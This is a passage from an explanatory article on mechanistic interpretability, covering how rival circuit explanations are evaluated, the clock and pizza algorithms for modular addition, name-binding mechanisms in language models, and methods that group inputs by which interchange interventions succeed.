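When several explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats simplicity as one of a dozen or so explanatory virtues, which it defines as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list also includes unification (connecting many observations) and fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed).

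Simplicity can be measured in at least three ways. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is the length of its description, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and a ranking can also depend on which operations are counted. For XOR, "(p or q) and not (p and q)" takes four operations, while "(p and not q) or (q and not p)" takes five. If negation is not counted, since a neural network needs only a change of sign for it, both formulas take three. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

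A more serious objection is that a network need not be simple. Training rewards correct outputs and may leave redundant parts in place. For the IOI circuit, choosing the simpler version would have wrongly left out the backup heads, just as choosing by faithfulness would have.

Simplicity is more useful against flexible alignment maps, provided that researchers count the map as part of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

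log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the data given E, and k(E) measures the complexity of E. A map that stores thousands of answers has a large k, so it should lose to a simple map with nearly the same accuracy. The Pythia results support this approach. The random model with 410 million parameters needed a complicated map, whereas late in training a map with one or two layers was enough for a perfect score.

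It is hard to decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that probe researchers debated the same question years earlier. Those researchers proposed several solutions, such as limiting how much a probe could memorise or measuring its description length, but never agreed on one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most optimistic about compact proofs, which favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. This method separated the rival accounts of the networks trained on S₅. But nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where choosing between rival explanations matters most.

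### New interventions and new inputs

Another response, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is to adopt stricter criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and requires a justification for leaving out any component. This would rule out many of their 85 XOR circuits, since anyone proposing a circuit that omits half of a working network would have to show that the omitted half does nothing.

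If the alignment map is unrestricted, running more interchange interventions won't help rule out a false algorithm. Sutter's theorem covers all of them, including combinations of several at once, so a false algorithm could still get a perfect score. The theorem doesn't cover interventions that insert values no input could produce. But these put the network in states it would never normally enter, and a failure there may reveal little about how it works otherwise.

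New inputs can often distinguish between explanations that fit the training data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data could show which. A "doctor" neuron would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which may be an undesirable bias, while a "male" neuron would only express a gender the model already represents. A sentence about a female doctor would show which of the two the neuron represents.

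Sutter and colleagues found that new inputs can expose a false alignment in much the same way. In their main IOI experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested on different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, apparently because the map had learned something about particular names. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

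A team that tests its explanation only on more data of the same kind could easily miss that it is false. For the networks trained to evaluate "(a and b) or (b and c)", the false procedure did about as well as the true one even though the test inputs were new random vectors. An XOR network has only four inputs, so once a researcher has tried them all, only a new kind of intervention can distinguish the remaining explanations.

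### Rivals that may be the same explanation

Some of these rival explanations may not really conflict. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network are related in this way, it may not matter which one a method returns.

To use this idea, researchers need to know when two explanations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

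By this standard, the two readings of the small XOR network are different. Another network, with u = ReLU(p + q − 1), v = ReLU(p + q) and output v − 2u, also computes XOR, but its u is 0 unless both inputs are 1. We can read this u as AND but not as OR, so the network fits only one of the two readings. Both readings describe the same algorithm, "OR but not AND", and disagree only about where its parts are. That difference matters to someone who plans to edit neuron u, but not to someone who only wants the algorithm.

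The two procedures for "(a and b) or (b and c)" are also distinct, competing explanations. They always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables, and linear maps could distinguish networks trained on one from networks trained on the other.

Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation. Given two networks, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of its original network than to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation maps one set of activations to the other. The score is 1 if the variants are equally close to both networks and 0 if they are always closer to their original.

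The measure was tested on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers include each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six programs did this, four by sorting and two by counting, and each was used to make 100 networks. Networks that ran the same program had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure also picked up broad similarities.

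On IOI, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

The method depends on linearity in the same way as DAS, and for pretrained models it needs a circuit as a starting point. If that circuit leaves out part of the mechanism, some of the variants will have a damaged mechanism, and the comparison may be wrong. The method doesn't require anyone to know the shared interpretation. This is convenient for carrying a good explanation from a small model to a large one, but it also means two networks can score 1 when nobody has the right explanation of either.

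## How were missing mechanisms found in well-studied cases?

In two well-documented cases, an explanation passed its tests, but researchers later found a mechanism it had left out. One case involves small networks that add numbers, and the other involves language models that track who did what. The papers are detailed enough to show what exposed each gap and whether the original tests could have exposed it.

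### The clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so. Later papers call their algorithm the clock:

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency.
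2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, which is highest when c is the right answer.

The logit from one circle is

Q_clock = cos(w(a + b − c))

On a single circle the right answer barely beats its neighbours, so the network adds up the logits from five circles with different frequencies.

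The sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing everything else cut its loss (a measure of error) by 70 per cent. The main checks gave similar results on four more networks with different random starting points.

### The pizza

Step 2 needs multiplication, which attention can supply because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on other tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59, an ordinary one for comparison and one with its attention fixed so that it always weighted both numbers equally.

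The network with fixed attention still learned to add, but two measurements didn't fit the clock. In a clock, nudging the embedding of a generally affects a logit differently from nudging the embedding of b. In the fixed-attention network, the two effects were 99 per cent similar, compared with 33 per cent in the ordinary network. The logit of the right answer also depended on a − b, which doesn't appear in the clock formula.

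Zhong and colleagues then worked out an algorithm that would behave this way. The network averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 3 and 11 lies towards 1, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 2. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and for that it needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The lines cut the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". The logit is

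Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The table compares the two formulas for four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12, using one circle with k = 1. The "lead" is the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one.

| a, b | a − b | Clock logit of right answer | Clock lead | Pizza logit of right answer | Pizza lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
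| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 8, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 9, 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 10, 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the last row are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, but their sum is 4, so a single pizza isn't enough to distinguish these pairs. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors, and the network compensates by combining circles. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle and 91.4 per cent when they left it three. The ordinary network, also with three circles, scored 100 per cent.

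To sort networks automatically, they defined distance irrelevance:

q = (average spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b) / (its spread over all pairs)

Spread means standard deviation. q is 0 if a − b fully determines the logit and close to 1 if the logit does not depend on a − b. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the ordinary one scored 0.85.

The discovery of the pizza algorithm began with a question about an operation that the known algorithm, the clock, needed. The clock had not failed any test on the network for which Nanda and colleagues proposed it. Zhong and colleagues also found a pizza, after several tries, in a much wider network with ordinary attention, so disabling attention is not the only way to produce one.

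### Would the original tests have flagged a pizza?

Most of them would not. A pizza network also uses a few circles, produces its answers using the same sines and cosines, and fails without them.

A poor fit to the logits might have warned researchers that a network wasn't using the clock formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial data generated by the other. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance and the pizza formula 99 per cent. These clock scores are well below the original 95 per cent. But Nanda and colleagues hadn't set a minimum score for accepting the formula, and someone who knew only the clock formula could have attributed the unexplained variance to imperfect training.

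In other pizza networks, researchers would have had no warning that the clock was the wrong mechanism. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of a network with fixed attention, and the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent for the pizza formula. The clock formula fitted this network better than the network it was originally derived from.

They traced the puzzle to a smaller component in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

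−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This term is largest where the pizza logit is smallest, and it is negative where the pizza logit is largest. Adding it with a weight of 0.42 changes the pizza logits in the table from 1, 0.87, 0.50 and 0 to 0.58, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.42. This removes most of the dependence on a − b, so the corrected pizza's outputs look much like a clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed components with the same formula, which they called "accompanying pizzas". They thought these mattered little, because their network kept 99.7 per cent of its accuracy without them. They had also trained with a much stronger penalty on large weights and suspected that this removed such components, so the two teams' networks may really have differed.

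The ablations would have been even less help. In one of them, Nanda and colleagues reduced the neurons to their terms in cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), and the loss fell by 77 per cent. In a pure pizza network, the same operation would replace the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with its average, about 0.64. This would turn the pizza algorithm into the clock algorithm and remove its weakness on numbers opposite each other on the circle. The loss would probably fall again, and the researchers would take this as confirmation that the network used the clock algorithm.

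Researchers had the best chance of finding the missing mechanism in the attention heads. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads in their network did some of the multiplication, and no head can do this in a network with fixed attention. However, they attributed the multiplication to both the attention and MLP layers without explaining how the MLP did its share, so a researcher could have assumed that the MLP did all of it when attention was fixed.

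Now that the pizza algorithm is known, it is easy to check for. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds the pizza formula to the clock formula and measures how much the fit improves. Explained variance rose by at most 0.0012 for its trained networks, compared with 0.19 for an artificial instance of the pizza algorithm. The original team could have run this test with the data available to them if they had thought of the pizza algorithm.

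### Inside the middle layer

In the pizza algorithm, the MLP has to double an angle, turning the direction of the midpoint, w(a + b)/2, into w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so a few absolute values could approximate the doubling. Real networks used a more complicated combination of dozens of neurons.

Yip and colleagues found the pattern in that combination. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction φ, and its output weights point in the direction 2φ. The directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral:

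∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn. In the main network, the actual sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent.

Researchers knew about this gap, since the earlier papers clearly didn't explain the layer. Filling it still took a new idea, and the resulting explanation may not cover every network. It requires each neuron's input and output frequencies to match, which was true of every neuron in 100 of the 151 networks the team trained. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treated how neurons that each handle one frequency combine into a precise algorithm as an open question.

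### One algorithm under two names?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

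This can work only approximately modulo 59, because 59 is prime. On a circle with frequency 17, the neighbours of a number are the numbers 7 away from it, because 17 × 7 is 1 more than a multiple of 59. On a circle with frequency 3, they are 20 away. Suppose the right answer is 10. The numbers within two steps of it are 55, 3, 10, 17 and 24 on the first circle, and 29, 49, 10, 30 and 50 on the second. Only 10 is in both sets. Real neurons respond to wider sets, and more strongly near the middle, so networks use a few more circles.

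The paper calls these sets approximate cosets and proves that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer modulo 59 will score higher than every wrong answer, by a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight frequencies are enough for the same guarantee. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

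Unusually, the paper describes how the idea arose. The team expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus had suitable factors. Early results were encouraging, but many networks learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, along with several that didn't. The team compared the neurons for the two kinds of frequency and found no meaningful difference. The prediction had failed, so the team loosened the theorem until it covered the results.

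McCracken and colleagues' account mostly redescribes the earlier ones rather than correcting them. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring graphs that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their template likewise leaves open whether the network multiplies coordinates or averages points, which was the whole difference between the clock and the pizza. The account also makes new predictions, such as the number of frequencies, and extends to deeper networks. The paper links it to the coset explanation of networks trained on S₅, but this is weak support because compact proofs based on that explanation guaranteed nothing about those networks.

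In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, argue that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice", which would correct earlier work. They downloaded one clock and one pizza released by Zhong and colleagues, and plotted the inputs to the neurons in each frequency group. A clock should produce a circle on which position depends only on a + b, but both networks produced a filled disc, as a pizza should. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, distance irrelevance and the gradient measure also did not always separate the two architectures.

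If this is right, the original account was wrong about step 2 even for the kind of network that inspired it. But the question is still open, because the paper's theorem rules out clocks by assuming that each first-layer neuron adds a function of a to a function of b, which excludes multiplication by attention. The assumption fits most neurons well, but the paper reports that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to a + b, and its table labels the difference in gradient symmetry between the architectures "very strong". Networks with ordinary attention probably do some multiplying, and the dispute is partly about how much is enough to count as a clock.

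### Who loves pie?

The second case involves ordinary language models. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" To do so, it must link, or bind, each name to the right food and later retrieve that link.

According to the prevailing account, models do this by position. The model works out that "pie" is in the second clause and fetches the name from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reviews the evidence for this account. Studies with two or three clauses supported it well. Studies with seven also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly, so researchers had published evidence of a large gap between the account and the models' behaviour before anyone explained it.

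Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 clauses. A model's answer followed the positional information they patched in for the first and last clauses, but only about 20 per cent of the time for clauses in the middle.

They proposed two further mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model finds the clause that contains the word in the question and returns the word paired with it. But these models can attend only to earlier words. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't yet seen "tea", so it can't store "tea" alongside "Tim" for the question "Who loves tea?" They therefore suggested a reflexive mechanism, in which the model retrieves a pointer to the answer word itself and then follows it. The architecture showed that such questions needed another mechanism, much as the missing multiplication did in the first case.

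### A swap with four possible answers

To distinguish the mechanisms, the researchers needed pairs of prompts for which each one predicts a different answer. One pair works like this:

- **Original prompt:** Four clauses pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order. The question is what Tim loves.
- **Source prompt:** The clauses now pair Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea. The question is what Ann loves.

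They took the activations at the last token of the source prompt, at a layer where the model has gathered what it needs to retrieve the answer but hasn't retrieved it yet. They then inserted these activations at the same place in the run on the original prompt.

| Mechanism | Information carried over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |
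| None of these | nothing | tea |

The order of the clauses matters because, if both prompts had contained the same list and differed only in the question, all three mechanisms would have produced the same answer. The positional account could then have scored perfectly on a model that never used position.

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the source prompt, so the patch might have carried over a finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, the researchers changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. A finished answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model didn't output "cod" when patched at the chosen layer, but it did when patched one layer later, which rules out the possibility that it never outputs foods that aren't in the prompt.

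Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from three families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The models rely mainly on position at both ends of the list. In the middle, they rely on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its clause, on the reflexive one when it comes first, and on both when it is in between. Many answers matched none of the three predictions, but these clustered around the clause that the positional information pointed to. The positional account was therefore partly right. The models do use position, but their positional information is imprecise in the middle of a list.

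### How well does the combined account predict?

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in one formula. It gives the item in clause i the score

Y_i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where i_P is in the list. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights for the lexical and reflexive terms also vary with position.

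They fitted the formula to the results of interventions on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and tested it on held-out combinations of clauses. The measure was Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The columns show the answer's position in clauses that contain three items.

| Version | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
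| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position, with lexical and reflexive | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, while the old account averages 0.44, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly. This comparison is a little unfair to the old account, because its exact version puts all its probability on one clause and so scores very poorly whenever the model spreads its probability across clauses. Blurring the position, without adding a new mechanism, raises the old account's average to 0.76. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for the rest of the improvement, and the drops in the second and third rows occur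 where the theory predicts.

The score of 0.95 also measures how well the formula matches distributions that are each averaged over 150 interventions, so the formula could score well and still mispredict individual prompts. The formula adds the three signals, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed that they interact. For example, the lexical signal gets stronger when it points close to the positional one, and weaker when it points close to the reflexive one. When the researchers inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional information about the first half of the list almost disappeared.

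### Why the successes are a biased sample

In both cases, the decisive evidence came from changing the conditions. Holding attention constant revealed the Pizza algorithm, and longer lists showed how much the positional account failed to explain. More tests of the original kind would probably have kept confirming the original explanations. Researchers can therefore test an explanation under conditions where its mechanism should work poorly, such as in a network that lacks an operation the explanation requires.

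In each case, people constructed the missing mechanism themselves. Measurements such as the dependence on a − b constrained what they could propose, but no search procedure found the pizza or reflexive pointer mechanisms. Researchers have since automated part of the diagnosis for the positional account.

We know about these two cases only because somebody found the gap. They therefore don't show that the field usually notices its omissions, and we can't use them to estimate how often accepted explanations are incomplete or what share of the gaps a given test would catch. Both cases also received unusual attention. Several teams have analyzed networks that do modular addition, whereas many published circuits have probably never been re-examined.

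Neither algorithm accounts for all the networks that learn modular addition. Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles by their strict criterion. In transformers with two to four layers, 6 to 12 per cent did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional loops, and the researchers left detailed analysis of the algorithms in these networks to future work.

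## Can the errors of a wrong explanation be used to build the right one?

When an explanation fails its tests on some pairs of inputs, anything those pairs have in common may point to a distinction that the network makes and the explanation leaves out. The pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b was a clue of this kind, but people found it by measuring one network closely.

Li and colleagues search for such clues with a procedure they call bucketing. They start with an explanation that has a moderate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), sort the inputs into groups within which the explanation works, and look for what distinguishes the groups.

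### Sorting inputs by which swaps work

Researchers first discard every input that the network answers incorrectly, so that they don't mistake the network's failures for the explanation's. They choose a variable X from the explanation and use distributed alignment search (DAS), or another alignment method, to find activations V that might hold it. Then they try swaps between all pairs of inputs in a sample. Two inputs i and j are interchange-consistent if the explanation correctly predicts the swap in both directions:

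N(j; V ← i) = A(j; X ← i) and N(i; V ← j) = A(i; X ← j)

As before, N is the network's output and A is the explanation's prediction. If the explanation has several variables, a pair of inputs is consistent only if the condition holds for each of them. Researchers then draw a graph with a point for each input and a line between every consistent pair. In a set of inputs where the explanation holds perfectly, a line joins every pair, so the set is a clique.

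The idea of looking for subsets on which an explanation holds is several years old. In 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, reported that a BERT model matched a proposed algorithm for entailment and negation on parts of their dataset. Requiring perfection is too strict, though, because a single failed swap is enough to break up a clique. Li and colleagues therefore accept any group with

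density = (consistent pairs) / (all pairs) ≥ 0.98

A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 of them may fail.

No known algorithm finds the largest such group efficiently in every graph, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search:

1. Start from one of the ten inputs with the most lines.
2. Keep adding whichever input leaves the density highest, and stop when any addition would take it below 0.98.
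3. Do this for all ten starting points and keep the largest group.
4. Remove that group from the graph and repeat. The inputs left at the end form the last group.

Finally, researchers train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the groups probably reflect something stable about the inputs rather than an accident of the sample. The features the classifier relies on can also help researchers identify how the groups differ.

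### Rebuilding a formula from its output

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to read six tokens and decide whether a formula was true. The formula combines three conditions:

- o1: the third and fifth tokens differ.
- o2: the first and sixth tokens differ.
- o3: the second and fourth tokens match.

The right answer is o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3, where o4 stands for "o1 and o2". The conditions o1, o2 and o3 are each true about half the time. The trained network was right on 99.7 per cent of test inputs.

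The starting explanation had only one variable, the answer o5, and didn't describe how the network reaches it. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for o5 at the end of the prompt, where the network has to produce the answer. It also found a weaker alignment, with an IIA of about 0.78, at an earlier token in layer 7. Li and colleagues studied the weaker alignment because the better one had almost no errors to learn from.

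If the earlier place holds only o3, a swap there gives the network the source input's o3 but keeps the base input's o4. The explanation predicts that the network will output the source's answer. This prediction is wrong only when the source's o3 is false and the two inputs differ in o4, which happens in 19 per cent of swaps. The IIA would therefore be 0.81, close to the measured 0.78.

The same reasoning gives the graph:

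| o4 | o3 | Share of inputs | Consistent with inputs where |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 37.5% | o4 is false |
| false | true | 37.5% | o4 is false or o3 is true |
| true | true | 12.5% | o4 is true or o3 is true |
| true | false | 12.5% | o4 is true |

The largest clique contains every input with o4 false, which is 75 per cent of the total. Once the search removes it, the inputs with o4 true form a second clique. Li and colleagues found this split in the real network. The two groups differ in o4, the missing variable. Within the larger group, o5 equals o3, so a place that holds only o3 can't be distinguished from one that holds the answer.

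They then added o4 to the explanation and repeated the process. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for o4 late in the prompt and a weaker one at an earlier token. They grouped the inputs by swaps at the earlier token. In the main group, o1 was always false, which suggested splitting o4 into o1 and o2. A separate search confirmed that o1 was at that token and that o3 was where the first alignment had scored 0.78.

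The separate search matters because the second grouping is weak evidence by itself. When o1 is false, o4 is false too, so the explanation predicts that swaps within the main group will change nothing. That prediction would also hold for a location that contained nothing relevant.

The split can also depend on the mix of inputs. In the table, all inputs with o3 true form another clique, which covers half the total. If o3 had been true 80 per cent of the time, that clique would have been the largest, and the first split would have been on o3 instead of o4.

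### Telling two equivalent formulas apart

The formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" always gives the same answer as "(o1 and o2) or o3". Li and colleagues trained the network only on inputs and answers, so it could have learned either. They conclude that it uses "(o1 and o2) or o3".

The first grouping can't establish this. A network that followed the rival formula would also have to compute o3 somewhere. The two formulas are equivalent, so swapping o3 there would have the same effect on the answer and produce the same graph.

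The nearly perfect alignment for o4 is the better evidence, because the rival formula never computes that variable. A network using the rival would instead compute "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3". Swapping both would also carry over the source's o3, so predictions based on o4 would be wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier finding that linear maps can distinguish networks trained on two equivalent formulas.

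Li and colleagues report alignment searches for o1 to o4 but not for the rival's two intermediate variables. Low scores for those two variables would have strengthened the case.

They describe the result as recovering the hypothesis "from scratch", which is too generous. One of their classifiers used the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 as its features, so they already had the right variables. Somebody without those variables would have had two sets of six-token strings and no obvious reason to compare the third token with the fifth. The procedure constructed o4 in the sense that the original explanation didn't contain it, but given the three labels, it selected o4 from the 256 possible true-or-false functions of three conditions.

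The other classifier needed no such labels. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, and its predictions largely agreed with the first classifier's. This shows that the network's activations contain information about the split, though somebody still has to work out what the split means.

### Two larger models

Li and colleagues next tried the positional account of how language models link names to objects. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?"

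They tested 512 prompts in all pairings, and only 24 per cent of pairs were consistent. Most prompts in the main group asked about the first three statements or the last one, while most of the others asked about the fourth to ninth. A rule based only on these positions picked out a set of prompts with an IIA of 90 per cent and a density of 81 per cent. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached an IIA of 98 per cent and a density of 97 per cent.

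A group this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the same number of lines were placed at random among 512 points, the largest clique would probably have fewer than ten members.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found by hand that the positional account fails in the middle of a list. Bucketing found the same failure automatically, but it did not supply the lexical or reflexive mechanism that people had proposed to explain it. One reason is that the graph records only whether each swap succeeded, not which wrong answer the model gave. In the earlier experiment, the wrong answers were the most useful evidence because each mechanism predicted a different one.

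The third test used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts such as "People in Paris speak". Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds a city's language separately from its country, continent and other attributes. They used a version of DAS that rewards swaps for changing the language and penalises them for changing anything else. The resulting alignment had an IIA of just 14.3 per cent on held-out examples.

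About 10 per cent of pairs were consistent. The search separated English-speaking cities and then Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98 per cent. The remaining cities were left in a group with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

The groups would look much the same if the subspace had nothing to do with language. If swapping it never changed the output, a swap between Madrid and Bogotá would count as a success, because the explanation predicts "Spanish" before and after, while a swap between Madrid and London would count as a failure. Each language would form its own clique, and the search would find the most common languages first. So the experiment confirms that the alignment is bad, but the groups don't show how the model stores a city's language.

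The algorithm that Li and colleagues give omits an older safeguard that would have caught this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) also searched for the largest clique, using 1,000 examples and a million ordered pairs, but required the clique to contain at least one "impactful" swap, meaning one that changes the output. No group of cities that share a language could meet this requirement.

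### Combining partial explanations

If an explanation works for only some inputs, researchers can look for another that works for the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) presents a way to do this.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X + Y + Z, and wrote down seven explanations of what a layer might hold. In three of them, the layer holds one of the numbers on its own, and in another three, it holds the sum of two. The last requires only that it hold the total.

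The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had added all of them by layer 11. Between those layers, every explanation except the last was only partly accurate. The last was accurate in every layer, but only trivially, because it treats the whole calculation as a single step, and a large enough part of any layer can carry the information required to produce the total.

A combined model divides the inputs among several explanations. For example, one explanation might be that the network computes X + Y first, used when X is small, and another that it computes Y + Z first, used when X is larger. To find the division, Pîslar and colleagues build a graph like the one above for each explanation, except that a pair scores 0.5 if the swap works in only one direction. For each explanation, they find the largest set of inputs whose average score stays above a chosen threshold. The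 explanation with the largest set gets those inputs, and the process repeats with the rest. Any inputs that no other explanation can cover go to the trivial one.

This creates a trade-off between two quantities. Faithfulness is the IIA on the inputs assigned to each explanation. Strength is the share of inputs that have a non-trivial explanation:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial explanation) / (all inputs)

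Assigning every input to the trivial explanation always gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't reveal this unless strength is reported too.

The clearest gains came from a second task, in which GPT-2 Small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". The task had 64 possible inputs. In the comparisons that Pîslar and colleagues highlight, with faithfulness set at 100 per cent, each explanation alone covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combined pair covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. With faithfulness set at 80 per cent, every explanation covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference.

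Some improvement was inevitable, because the method starts with the best single explanation and can only add inputs to it. The size of the improvement is more informative, but with only 64 inputs and several explanations to choose from, some sets of inputs may fit an explanation by chance. The score also counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same explanation, so it doesn't test cases where the network uses different mechanisms for the base and the source.

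Gur-Arieh and colleagues adapted this approach for their three-mechanism formula, using weights instead of strictly dividing the inputs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to pronouns. A prompt might introduce a technician who uses "they", mention a customer who uses "she", and then ask for the technician's pronoun. A model could retrieve the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or follow the stereotype that technicians are men. No single mechanism explained the models' behaviour, but a combination accounted for 91 to 99.5 per cent of it.

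That figure is less impressive than it looks. On a prompt like this one, the three mechanisms predict "they", "she" and "he", and Trinley and colleagues compared only the probabilities of those three pronouns, so one of the mechanisms always predicts the pronoun to which the model gives the highest probability. The weights still have to fit many prompts, so a good fit isn't guaranteed, but a fourth mechanism could easily go unnoticed.

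All three mechanisms also came from earlier research on how models behave. Combining explanations greatly enlarges the hypothesis set, since there are many ways to divide or weight the inputs, but a person still had to propose each explanation being combined. If the network uses a mechanism that nobody has proposed, the most this method can do is leave the affected inputs to the trivial explanation, so that researchers know which inputs to investigate.

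### What bucketing could not supply

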